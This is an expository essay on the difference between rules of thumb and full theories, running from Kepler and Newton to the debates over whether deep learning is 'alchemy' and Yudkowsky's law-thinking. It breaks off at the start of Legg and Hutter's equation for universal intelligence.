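# Working rules of thumb and complete theories of intelligence

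## What rules of thumb and theories are, and what is missing for intelligence

A heuristic, or rule of thumb, is a rule that usually gives good results with little effort, but it is not guaranteed to work, and often nobody knows why it does. A scientific theory must let people work out why a rule works and where it will stop working. Physicists have such theories for the motion of planets and the flow of heat. Nobody has a complete theory of intelligence, which would explain and predict intelligent behaviour in people, animals and machines from common principles. People still make many decisions by rules of thumb, psychologists measure intelligence without agreeing on what it is, and engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) with methods they found largely by trial and error. Whether engineering without a complete theory is sound or fragile depends partly on what rules and theories each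 provide.

### Heuristics

"Heuristic" means "serving to discover". The mathematician George Polya, in *How to solve it* (1945), used it for reasoning that is provisional and only plausible. One of his examples asks which four-sided figure with a given perimeter has the greatest area. Among all figures of equal perimeter the circle has the greatest area, and the square is the four-sided figure most like a circle, so the square is a natural guess. Polya then tries an easier part of the problem, considering only rectangles. A rectangle with sides a and b has area ab, while the square with the same perimeter has area (a + b)²/4. The square is larger whenever (a − b)² > 0, which holds for every rectangle that is not a square. This proves the guess for rectangles but not for other four-sided figures. Polya compared heuristic reasoning to the scaffolding around a building, and objected only to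 presenting it as proof.

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, took the term from Polya and applied it to decisions. To choose the best option, a person would have to know all the alternatives, work out the consequences of each, and compare them on one scale. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described what people can do instead, which he called satisficing. For example, a house seller decides what price would be good enough, considers offers as they come, and takes the first that reaches it. The seller raises this standard if good offers are plentiful and lowers it if they are scarce.

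A heuristic can also look like exact mathematics. Simon and three colleagues studied how a factory should set production when demand is uncertain, a problem too large to solve exactly. They assumed that all the costs were quadratic (growing with the square of a quantity), which makes the best decision rule a simple linear formula that requires only the expected level of sales, not the full range of possibilities. The formula is optimal for the simplified factory but at best satisfactory for the real one.

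In *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt lists six properties that he finds in every heuristic he has studied. A heuristic does not guarantee a correct answer. It uses less memory, computation or other resources than the procedure it replaces. Its errors are systematic, occurring in certain classes of cases and often in a certain direction. It replaces the original problem with a related, easier one, and users may forget the substitution. It suits some purposes and not others, and it usually belongs to a family of similar rules. Wimsatt sees the same traits in biological adaptations. The caterpillar of the goldtail moth crawls toward light, which in spring leads it to the new leaves at the top of the plant. In a T-shaped maze with light at one end and leaves at the other, the caterpillar crawls toward the light and away from its food.

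Systematic error matters most to whether a heuristic can be trusted. Wimsatt argues that anyone who understands how a heuristic works should be able to predict when it will fail. The experimenter with the maze has this understanding, but someone who uses a rule without knowing why it works can't predict its errors, even though they are just as systematic.

### From a rule of thumb to a theory

Two kinds of knowledge lie between a rule of thumb and a full theory. An empirical law is a measured regularity, often a formula, that predicts well but that nobody has derived from anything deeper. A mechanism is an account of how a system's parts interact to produce the regularity. A full, first-principles theory derives observed regularities from basic assumptions, and the same derivation shows where those regularities should fail.

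The planets illustrate most of this. Those farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it, which is a useful rule of thumb. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a much more precise relation, now known as his third law: T² is proportional to a³, where T is the time of one orbit and a is the planet's mean distance from the Sun. With time in Earth years and distance in multiples of the Earth's distance, the law becomes T² = a³. Jupiter is 5.203 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last the square root of 5.203³, or about 11.87 Earth years. It actually lasts about 11.86. The Oxford mathematician Christopher Hollings writes in his lecture slides that Kepler's laws came "all from empirical evidence". Brackenridge (1996) notes in *The Key to Newton's Dynamics* that late in the seventeenth century astronomers still had to determine what force keeps a planet on the path these laws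 describe.

Isaac Newton supplied the derivation in 1687. For a circular orbit it takes two lines. A planet of mass m that travels round a circle of radius a in time T needs an inward force of 4π²ma/T² to hold it there. Gravity provides a force of GSm/a², where S is the mass of the Sun and G is a constant. Set the two equal and rearrange:

T² = (4π²/GS) a³

Kepler's law, which relates the square of a planet's year to the cube of the size of its orbit, follows from Newton's theory. The law takes this form because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If gravity grew in proportion to distance, every planet would have a year of the same length, however large its orbit.

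The two-line version treats the Sun as fixed, but Newton knew that the planet also pulls on the Sun and that both revolve around their common centre of gravity. In *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* he proved that this shortens the period by the factor √(S/(S + P)), where S is the mass of the Sun and P is the mass of the planet. Jupiter has roughly a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the correction shortens its period of nearly twelve Earth years by about two days. Kepler's law is therefore slightly wrong for every planet, and by a different amount for each. For two stars of equal mass the factor is √½, so the period is 29 per cent shorter than it would be around a fixed star. Newton's theory covered such pairs even though nobody in his day had measured one.

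So a theory adds reasons, limits and answers about untried cases, which no one could have got from Kepler's formula by checking it against more planets. The formula also contributed to the theory. Newton used the same relation between period and distance, as observed in the moons of Jupiter, as evidence that gravity follows an inverse-square law. The theory he built on that evidence then implied that the relation is not exact.

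Newton had no mechanism for gravity. He opened his treatment of mutual attraction by setting physical arguments aside in favour of mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, his theory of gravity remained in dispute for most of the eighteenth century, especially because it lacked a mechanism. A generation earlier, René Descartes had proposed that a whirling fluid carries the planets along, but this mechanism did not yield Kepler's laws. A science does not have to go through the steps of knowledge in order.

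Genetics better illustrates what a mechanism can do. Gregor Mendel's ratios describe how often traits appear together in offspring if each is inherited independently, but some pairs of traits don't fit these ratios. A review of Wimsatt's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recounts how Thomas Hunt Morgan and Alfred Sturtevant explained the exceptions. Genes sit in a line along chromosomes, and two that are close together are seldom separated when chromosomes exchange pieces. For three genes in a row, the rate of separation between the outer pair should then equal the sum of the rates for the two inner pairs. The measured rate was sometimes lower, which the mechanism also explained. Chromosomes can exchange pieces twice between distant genes, and the second exchange can undo the separation caused by the first. In *Reductionism and its heuristics*, Wimsatt (2006) claims that mechanisms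 in general have this advantage of explaining a regularity when it holds and helping to predict when it will not.

### Whether prediction is enough

Instrumentalists doubt that explanation deserves so much credit. They see theories as tools for prediction and judge them only by how well they predict. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that the only way to tell whether a theory is realistic enough is to see whether its predictions are good enough for their purpose. By that test, if markets behave as though firms maximised profit, it does not matter that no manager does the calculation.

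Herbert Simon criticised Friedman's argument on several grounds. Friedman's own example was the simple law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance and works well for many objects. Simon replied that the law works well only where air resistance is slight, so the assumption is close to true wherever the prediction is good. He also argued that successful predictions often fail to single out one theory. Demand for a product generally falls when its price rises, and economists had taken this as support for the theory that buyers maximise their satisfaction. But Gary Becker had shown that many other decision rules, some of them irrational, lead to the same result, because a higher price by itself changes what people can afford. Researchers can also test the assumptions directly by watching people make decisions, even second by second, instead of relying on market totals alone.

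Realists hold that a theory's success is a reason to think it describes the world at least roughly, because otherwise its correct answers about new cases would be a remarkable coincidence. Wimsatt bases his realism on agreement between independent methods. If several fallible methods with different weaknesses give the same result, those weaknesses probably didn't produce it. The methods must actually be independent, though. Biologists built many models in which natural selection between groups had no significant effect, and the agreement between the models seemed to support that result. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade exposed errors in the models' assumptions, which Wimsatt later analysed. The models commonly assumed that migrants from all the groups mix in a single pool before new groups form, and that simplification all but guaranteed the result.

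The history of gravity helps both sides. Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, and physicists gave up Newton's picture of a force in favour of curved space and time. Newton's formulas survived as a very good approximation for slow bodies in weak gravity. Wimsatt requires any new theory to recover the main successes of the old one in this way. An instrumentalist can reply that only the predictions survived. The dispute makes little practical difference inside the range of validity, meaning the conditions under which a rule or theory holds, because people can simply use a formula that works. It matters at the edge of that range, because people can foresee the formula's failure only from some account of why it works, not from its past success.

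### What "complete" would mean for intelligence

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), distinguished three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information: what it computes, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. His example was a cash register. It does addition, which suits a shop because the total should not depend on the order in which the goods go through the till. It may add digits from right to left and carry, as children learn to do, or it may work in binary. The hardware could be gears or transistors. Knowledge at one level does not bring knowledge at the others. Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand the flight of birds by studying only feathers.

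A complete theory of intelligence would need linked answers at all three levels, for people, animals and machines. It would have to state what intelligence computes as clearly as one can for a cash register, explain which procedures achieve it, and show how brains and chips carry them out. Researchers should then be able to derive the regularities that psychologists and engineers now only measure, and work out where each breaks down. The theory would not have to predict every thought, just as Newton's theory did not have to track every grain of dust.

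Nobody is close to a complete theory of human intelligence. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, wrote in *How To Think Real Good* (2013), an essay on his website Meaningness: "Mostly, we have no idea how people figure things out." He proposed collecting heuristics instead. Machines are a stranger case because engineers can inspect everything inside them and still can't explain their intelligence. Knowing how engineers make these machines helps explain why.

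### Training a neural network

Most current AI comes from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output, such as the next word or a label. It contains a great many adjustable numbers, the weights, which usually start at random values. Training needs a collection of examples and a measure of error, the loss. A computer runs examples through the network, calculates the loss, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower it. Then it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In symbols:

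θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training, like the width of the network.

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, which multiplies its input. In this example, it trains on a single input, 2, for which the correct output is 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step raises w by 0.8 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step raises w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to the right answer, 3. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step overshoots to 5.8, the loss rises to about 31, and every further step increases it. This example has a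 full theory, so we can work out which learning rates succeed without trying any. Each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate, so training works for any rate between 0 and 0.25 and fails above that.

Large networks have billions of weights, and no comparable formula covers their training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to complexity rather than secrecy. The update rule is explicit, and researchers can record every weight at every step, but the network, the data, the measure of error and the learning rule interact in ways that nobody can yet reduce to a few principles. In Marr's terms, engineers know the hardware completely. They also know the procedure by which the network learns, but they mostly do not know the procedure it has learned, which is the subject of interpretability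 research.

Jamie Simon and colleagues expect a "mechanics" of learning that starts from the basic description of training, makes quantitative predictions and has clearly stated limits. They group some current findings, including the scaling laws that relate a network's loss to its size and data, with the laws of Kepler and Boyle. They also acknowledge that there is no unified framework yet and that theory plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning, a situation other researchers have likened to alchemy. If their programme fully succeeds, it will explain how networks learn, but a theory that also covers people and animals will still be missing.

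In a later essay, *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, Chapman gives a commercial example of this worry. A company applies a learning system to its advertising and the click rate rises by 0.73 per cent. If nobody quite knows why, he writes, "that might reverse tomorrow". It might, but Kepler's third law also had no derivation for nearly seventy years, and it continued to hold. To the people who relied on them, the law and the click rate would have looked much alike, since both had a good record and no explanation. This leaves open when unexplained success is good grounds for trust.

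## What AI researchers say about building without a theory

AI researchers have argued over how far to trust unexplained success since their field was about ten years old. Critics usually accuse the field of alchemy. Alchemists got useful results by trial and error, but they misunderstood matter and spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold by methods that could never work. The accusation has changed. In 1965 a philosopher argued that AI's early results were not steps towards intelligence. In 2017 two leading researchers accepted that the results were real but complained that nobody could say why the methods worked.

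### Dreyfus and the early programs

Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI work, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus described a pattern of quick success followed by stagnation. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Three years later, the chess program he had written with Newell and a colleague lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Machine translation had begun well, with dictionaries that converted one word at a time. After ten years and about 16 million dollars of government money, programs still could not choose the right meaning of a word from its context.

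Dreyfus objected to how researchers interpreted the early successes. They defined progress as movement towards the final goal, and he pointed out that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. A taller tree will not help, because climbing stops working long before the moon. Dreyfus thought AI's methods had the same kind of limit. The programs did well when they could list the possibilities and check them one by one. A human chess player first notices that a rook looks undefended, and only then counts out moves. Dreyfus argued that this noticing depends on a vague awareness of the whole board, which no list of explicit steps could reproduce.

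Dreyfus also criticised what Newell and Simon accepted as a theory. They had compared the steps of their General Problem Solver program with the words of a person thinking aloud about the same logic problem. The two matched, with five exceptions. In one, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program could not do. Newell and Simon still concluded that a finite set of laws could explain the person's behaviour. Dreyfus replied that Galileo could hardly have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. He argued that a theory must either cover its exceptions or show why we should expect them, as Newton's did for the small errors in Kepler's law.

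Dreyfus conceded that he could not refute people who preferred some concrete results now to waiting for a better kind of machine. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the AI researcher Seymour Papert accused him of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. Papert also mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

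Both sides were wrong about chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions, the approach that Dreyfus suspected was near its limit. Dreyfus was closer to the truth about everyday judgement, where the methods of 1965 did lack something. Nobody has written down the rules by which people understand a sentence in context, and the networks that now translate text learned to do it from examples. But those networks run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong to expect that such abilities would need an entirely different sort of machine.

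### The exchange of 2017

By 2017 neural networks were recognising speech and images in products that millions of people used. That December Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won a test-of-time award for a paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Hutson, in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, summarised the complaint that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous way to choose between network designs. François Chollet, another Google researcher, gave the learning rate as an example. He said people adopt favourite ways of tuning it without understanding why one is better than another.

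Within days of the speech, Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. Many listeners had taken the speech as a demand for more mathematics. Rahimi and Recht thought too much of the field's experimental work consisted of beating a standard test or trying things until something worked. They wanted researchers to work like experimental physicists, who simplify a complicated system and change one thing at a time. They did not ask anyone to invent less, and they regretted that Rahimi had skipped a sentence in the speech praising batch normalization, a training technique that works very well for reasons they said nobody understood.

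The addendum also describes a practical problem that comes from this lack of understanding. Engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent, the step-by-step training method, can train it, so the design and the method come to suit each other. If someone then substitutes a method that reduces the error on the training examples faster, the network may do worse on new examples. In most engineering, people can replace a part with a better one without trouble because they know what each part has to do, but nobody knows quite what the old training method was contributing.

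One of the speech's own examples fell apart on inspection. Training had failed after a change in how some software rounded numbers, which made the method look alarmingly delicate. A colleague found the cause in Adam, a popular version of gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average, v, of the squared slope g² for each weight:

v(new) = βv(old) + (1 − β)g²

The setting β is usually 0.999. The average starts at zero and is too low at first, so after t steps Adam divides it by 1 − βᵗ to compensate. The new software rounded 0.999 up to 1, which makes the divisor zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary software bug. They stood by two other cases, where changing only the order in which a computer added numbers led to a very different training result. The bug weakened their example but helped their general case, because a short investigation had replaced a mystery with an explanation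 anyone could check.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook and New York University, replied almost at once in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He wrote that theorists naturally choose simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. On this view, it is normal for a successful technology to lack a theory at first.

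LeCun also argued that demanding theory can do harm. Some learning methods have a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so any path that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, and nobody could prove that training would reach a good solution. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with guarantees, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. He compared them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing the keys are somewhere else.

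Later results support LeCun on an important point. Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that classical intuitions suggested training would get stuck in poor valleys of the loss and very large models would do badly on new examples. Deep learning contradicted both expectations. The theorems about convex methods were correct, but they didn't establish how well other methods would do, and people had treated the lack of a guarantee as a warning. LeCun's history is still one participant's account, and he was on the losing side during the years he describes. Computers were also much slower then and datasets much smaller, so a more open-minded field might not have got modern results much sooner.

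In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical methods speed up the work and fix immediate problems, and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He now said the problem was teaching. LeCun, he suggested, had probably become so good at building networks by running more experiments than almost anyone else. Newcomers lack that experience, and whole systems look like magic to them because nobody explains them in small pieces. Rahimi wanted people with LeCun's skill to turn some of it into simple experiments and simple theorems that others could learn from.

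This request is more modest than the word "alchemy" suggests, and harder to reject. The blog post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) complained that LeCun had argued against points Rahimi never made. That seems fair on guarantees, since Rahimi and Recht had not asked anyone to give up methods that lacked them. A theorist's post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, accepted LeCun's point about practical work but argued that someone who wants a map of the area, and not just the keys, has good reason to start where the light is best and work outwards.

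Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides wanted better understanding, and neither wanted to hold up useful inventions until it arrived. They disagreed about how much of a successful field's effort should go into explanation, and how worried to be in the meantime. Rahimi and his collaborators followed up in 2018 with a paper of examples and remedies. One remedy was the ablation study, in which researchers remove the parts of an algorithm one at a time and measure how much each contributes. An ablation study needs no theory and can show that a widely copied part does nothing, but it doesn't explain why the other parts work.

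### Sutton's argument against built-in theories

LeCun had said that theory arrives late. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made a different case for building AI without a theory in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that theories of how people think had misled AI researchers who built those theories into their systems.

Sutton saw the same sequence in several fields. Researchers put their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps quickly and is satisfying, but then the gains level off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a more general method that can use the extra computing power, by searching through possibilities or learning from data, overtakes the careful design. His examples included the chess victory of 1997 and speech recognition. In the 1970s, researchers wrote speech recognition programs that used knowledge of words,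 speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and these lost to statistical methods that used much less knowledge of speech and did much more calculation. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build only the methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

Sutton and Dreyfus both thought that writing out human thought as explicit rules was a mistake. Dreyfus took this as a reason to doubt that digital computers could become intelligent, while Sutton took it as a reason to let them learn.

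In a reply the same month, *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that people had designed important knowledge into the successful systems too. People usually design image networks to apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so that a cat in the corner counts as the same thing as a cat in the middle. The chess computer of 1997 also relied on grandmasters' advice about how to judge a position. So Sutton's lesson works better as a warning against building in too much knowledge than as a rule against building in any.

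Sutton's evidence also concerns only theories that are built into the machine. It doesn't count against a theory that explains why learning works, or one that engineers could use to choose a learning rate. And the bitter lesson is itself a rule of thumb. Sutton based it on a handful of cases and gave a plausible reason for it, that computing keeps getting cheaper. The lesson might not hold if that stopped, or if a problem offered little data and no way to practise.

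### The argument about language models

The old accusation of alchemy returned with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word. VentureBeat published remarks from a May 2023 talk in which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, compared training a neural network to alchemy. Asked whether ChatGPT had surprised him even though he had built it, Sutskever said that his company had built only "a process which builds the thing", and that the result was so mysterious that one could study it for years. In 2024 the computer scientist Zico Kolter gave a conference talk with the half-joking title *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*.

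In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their AI creations work, and that they are right to be. *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes his claim that this ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Amodei wanted interpretability research to move fast enough that people could examine a model's internal workings and find its faults before models became much more powerful, but he did not conclude that developers should wait for a complete theory. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had described the same gap more cheerfully in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), writing that capabilities were emerging faster than understanding of their principles and that the period was an exciting one for science.

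Amodei's "unprecedented" is hard to reconcile with LeCun's list of inventions that came before their theories. Farmers bred better crops and dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. If Amodei meant only that people had never before used something they could not explain, he was wrong. Sutskever's distinction makes better sense of the claim. The people who built early engines lacked a theory of heat, but they had designed every valve and knew what it was for. Nobody designed the procedure that a trained network follows. Breeding is more like training a network than engine-building is, but people expect networks to do intellectual work, such as writing software and giving medical advice.

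The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert, also speaking to VentureBeat, rejected LeCun's comparison. He said earlier engineering rested on natural science, so builders who understood how water behaves could design a small dam or a large one. Language models, however, had grown larger than anyone knew how to investigate. His point about size is good, but he oversimplifies the history, since some of the machines on LeCun's list worked long before the relevant science existed.

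Engineers who have no theory rely on testing, according to Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind. Tests in aeronautics confirm that an aircraft behaves as a well-understood theory requires, whereas in AI they take the place of the theory. Developers run a system on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring, then monitor it in use and correct the faults they find. Medicine has worked in a similar way with treatments that nobody fully understands, and Nguyen observes that people do not call doctors alchemists. He thinks deep learning has problems of its own, since researchers often can't tell whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the data.

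Testing is known to miss some systematic errors. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Such a network has partly learned to recognise pasture. It would score highly on a benchmark of ordinary farm photographs, and adding more of them would not expose the fault. Finding it requires either testing the network on a photograph such as a cow on a beach or knowing what features the network uses. Wimsatt found this kind of systematic error in heuristics.

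Some researchers deny that developers have to choose between building powerful models and understanding them. Bryon Aragam, quoted in the same article as Amodei, says that one can build the biggest and deepest network imaginable with interpretability included from the start. If that proves practical for the most capable models, developers' current ignorance of how their models work is partly a choice. Most developers have so far built their models first and tried to explain them afterwards.

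LeCun's position has changed less than it might seem. In *Learning Abstractions*, a 2026 conversation with Manyika, he says that AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that scaling and engineering resources won't answer the scientific question of how to reach very advanced intelligence. This resembles Rahimi's view only in part, because the breakthroughs LeCun has in mind are mostly new kinds of machine. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun therefore wants systems that discard unpredictable detail and make predictions about an abstract summary of the scene. He now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company named after this goal, so he has a commercial interest in his argument, as Amodei does in his.

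LeCun is still comfortable with prediction without explanation. He expects AI to give scientists models of cells, materials and turbulent fluids that predict well enough to be useful but explain nothing. But his views on how to conduct research have come close to what Rahimi and Recht asked for. He describes the whole scientific process as a way to stop people fooling themselves, and says he has watched ideas rise through industrial laboratories and look amazing because no one had tried to check them.

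### What researchers answer in surveys

Famous researchers may not be typical, and surveys give some idea of what others think. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of its community (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses, 67 per cent from people who worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent from corporate researchers. About a fifth of respondents were students. In the best-known result, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities.

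News reports made this sound firmer than it is. TechSpot attributed the figure to a survey of 475 researchers, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions about reasoning, 31 per cent those about robots and other embodied AI, and 36 per cent those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar proportion answered the questions about general intelligence, the figure means 76 per cent of about 150 to 260 people, who chose both to take the survey and to answer those questions. The wording also leaves open why a person doubts that scaling is enough. They may think a new invention is missing, as LeCun does, or that understanding is missing. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, holds something like the second view. He told New Scientist, in remarks that TechSpot repeats, that vast spending on scale without a comparable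 effort to understand the results had always seemed misplaced to him.

The questions on reasoning are more relevant to theory. About 72 per cent of respondents rated "explainability and verifiability" as very important (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale). Nearly 62 per cent thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques from symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules and logic, which is almost the opposite of Sutton's advice. Since then, systems that depend mainly on learning have solved research-level problems in mathematics. This makes the majority view look doubtful, although some of those systems also use formal proof checkers.

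In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed a larger sample of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning a correct explanation of the internal decision process that people can understand, whether or not the decision itself is right. Only 20 per cent gave this better than even odds. Participation was voluntary, and researchers with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

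Such testimony deserves a lot of weight as evidence of what is currently known. If anyone had a working theory of these systems, the people who build them would probably know and would have every reason to use it. Sutskever and Amodei were making admissions about their own products. LeCun, who resents the word "alchemy", agreed in 2017 that theory had not caught up with practice. People with such different interests are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

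Their forecasts deserve much less trust. Simon helped found the field, but he missed the date of the chess victory by thirty years. LeCun spent at least a decade trying to teach machines about the world by having them predict video, and he says in the 2026 conversation that he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. He was right about the method but wrongly expected it to succeed first with video, and nobody had a theory that could have predicted otherwise.

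## Arguments over whether intelligence has an exact theory, and what one would do for rules of thumb

Researchers can confirm that nobody has a theory of intelligence now, but not whether an exact one exists to be discovered or would help anyone who had it, so people have argued over those questions instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, discussed the usefulness of exact theories in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). Toolbox thinkers collect methods, fit them to the circumstances, and distrust talk of a single best way. Law thinkers believe there are facts about which way is best, even if nobody can follow it. *Law-Thinking*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where this debate mostly took place, compares the laws to physics and people's rough methods to engineering.

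### The shortest path and the left-hand rule

Yudkowsky's main example is a maze. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, but a walker at a fork can't see which branch is on that path. A walker with a poor memory may do better with the left-hand rule, which is to keep the left hand on the wall while walking. The hand follows the edge of one connected piece of wall, and if that piece runs from the entrance to the exit, the walker will get out.

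In a simple maze, a corridor runs round a square block of wall with 10-metre sides. The walker enters at the middle of the south side, and the exit passage leads off the outer wall at the middle of the east side. If we ignore the corridor's width, the shortest path turns right and is 10 metres long. A walker who uses the left-hand rule turns left, follows the outer wall round the west and north sides, and reaches the passage after 30 metres.

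Suppose the owner of the maze truthfully says that the shortest path goes right. The walker turns right, puts a left hand back on the wall and resumes the rule. But the wall on the left is now the block in the middle, which isn't connected to anything else. After 10 metres the walker passes the exit passage, which is on the right and looks like any other opening, and then circles the block forever. Following the owner's advice trapped the walker because the rule works only for someone who never breaks it. Yudkowsky concludes that turning left can be the wiser choice even when the shortest path goes right.

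The shortest path is still worth thinking about because it shows that the left-hand rule wastes 20 metres, which might prompt someone to write a phone app that maps the maze. It also shows when to stop looking for improvements, since no app can find a path of 9 metres.

A shortest path is a normative ideal, a standard of the best possible action whether or not anyone can carry it out. Yudkowsky thinks such ideals are easier to accept as facts. His main example is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has a disease, and that a test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have it and 10 per cent of people who don't. Among 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill will test positive, and so will 99 of the 990 who are well. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 108, or 1 in 12, chance of being ill.

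To see why this is a fact and not just advice, give each forecast a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 for ill and 0 for well. If the correct probability is p and a doctor states q, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nobody can avoid the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A doctor who says 90 per cent after every positive test has an average penalty of about 0.74, while one who says 1/12 has about 0.08. The formula applies even to doctors who have never heard of Bayes' rule, just as Sadi Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines holds whatever their designers know.

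### Chapman's objections

In a Twitter exchange that Yudkowsky quotes, David Chapman described rationalism as the claim that "one weird trick" guarantees the best result. The writer Julia Galef answered that one correct model exists in theory, that no single rule could approximate it in practice, and that people look for tricks that bring them closer to it. Chapman replied with the toolbox view, that rationality is a bag of tricks for different situations rather than one well-defined thing. He later suggested that their real disagreement might be over whether it is good to have a standard that nobody can meet, even in principle.

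His 2013 essay on Meaningness gives a more specific reason for doubt. Bayes' rule is useful only after someone has listed the possible explanations and decided what counts as evidence, and Chapman thinks this is usually most of the work. Anyone looking for the cause of manic depression could treat every grain of sand in the universe as a separate hypothesis. Researchers dismiss these hypotheses without a calculation because they already know roughly what sort of answer to expect. The doctor with the test can use the formula to calculate 1/12, but had to think of that disease without it.

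Chapman also drew on his master's thesis, which studied how a robot can plan several actions, such as stacking a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one when it can lift only one block at a time. If it starts by putting red on green, it is stuck. Chapman found a method that always produced a correct plan, but he also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take impossibly long on hard cases. Yet people act all day long. He and Phil Agre concluded that researchers had been working on the wrong problem, and spent a couple of years watching how people do things. A cook making scrambled eggs needs very little planning, because he can see the state of the eggs in the pan. Chapman and Agre wrote programs that likewise looked for information when they needed it, and these programs coped with uncertainty without representing probabilities.

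This suggests that the laws cover a smaller part of thinking than their admirers believe, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose laws are supposed to hold even for methods that don't use them. Chapman's story also includes a success for law-thinking that he doesn't point out. He stopped looking for a fast general planner because of a theorem about what any planner could do, and no amount of experience with particular planners could have proved it.

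Yudkowsky admits that law thinkers often go wrong. They may mistake their current method for the ideal, or forget the conditions attached to it. For example, the shortest path is not the best one for a person in a wheelchair if it includes stairs, and a cyclist might do better to ride around the outside. He recommends being able to think both ways.

His case is harder to make than the maze suggests. A shortest path through a maze must exist because everyone agrees in advance on how to measure one, but intelligence has no agreed measure, and it isn't obvious that different kinds of thinking lie on one scale.

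### An equation for intelligence

The best-known attempt to supply such a measure came from two AI researchers who later worked at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and others and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into an equation:

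Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

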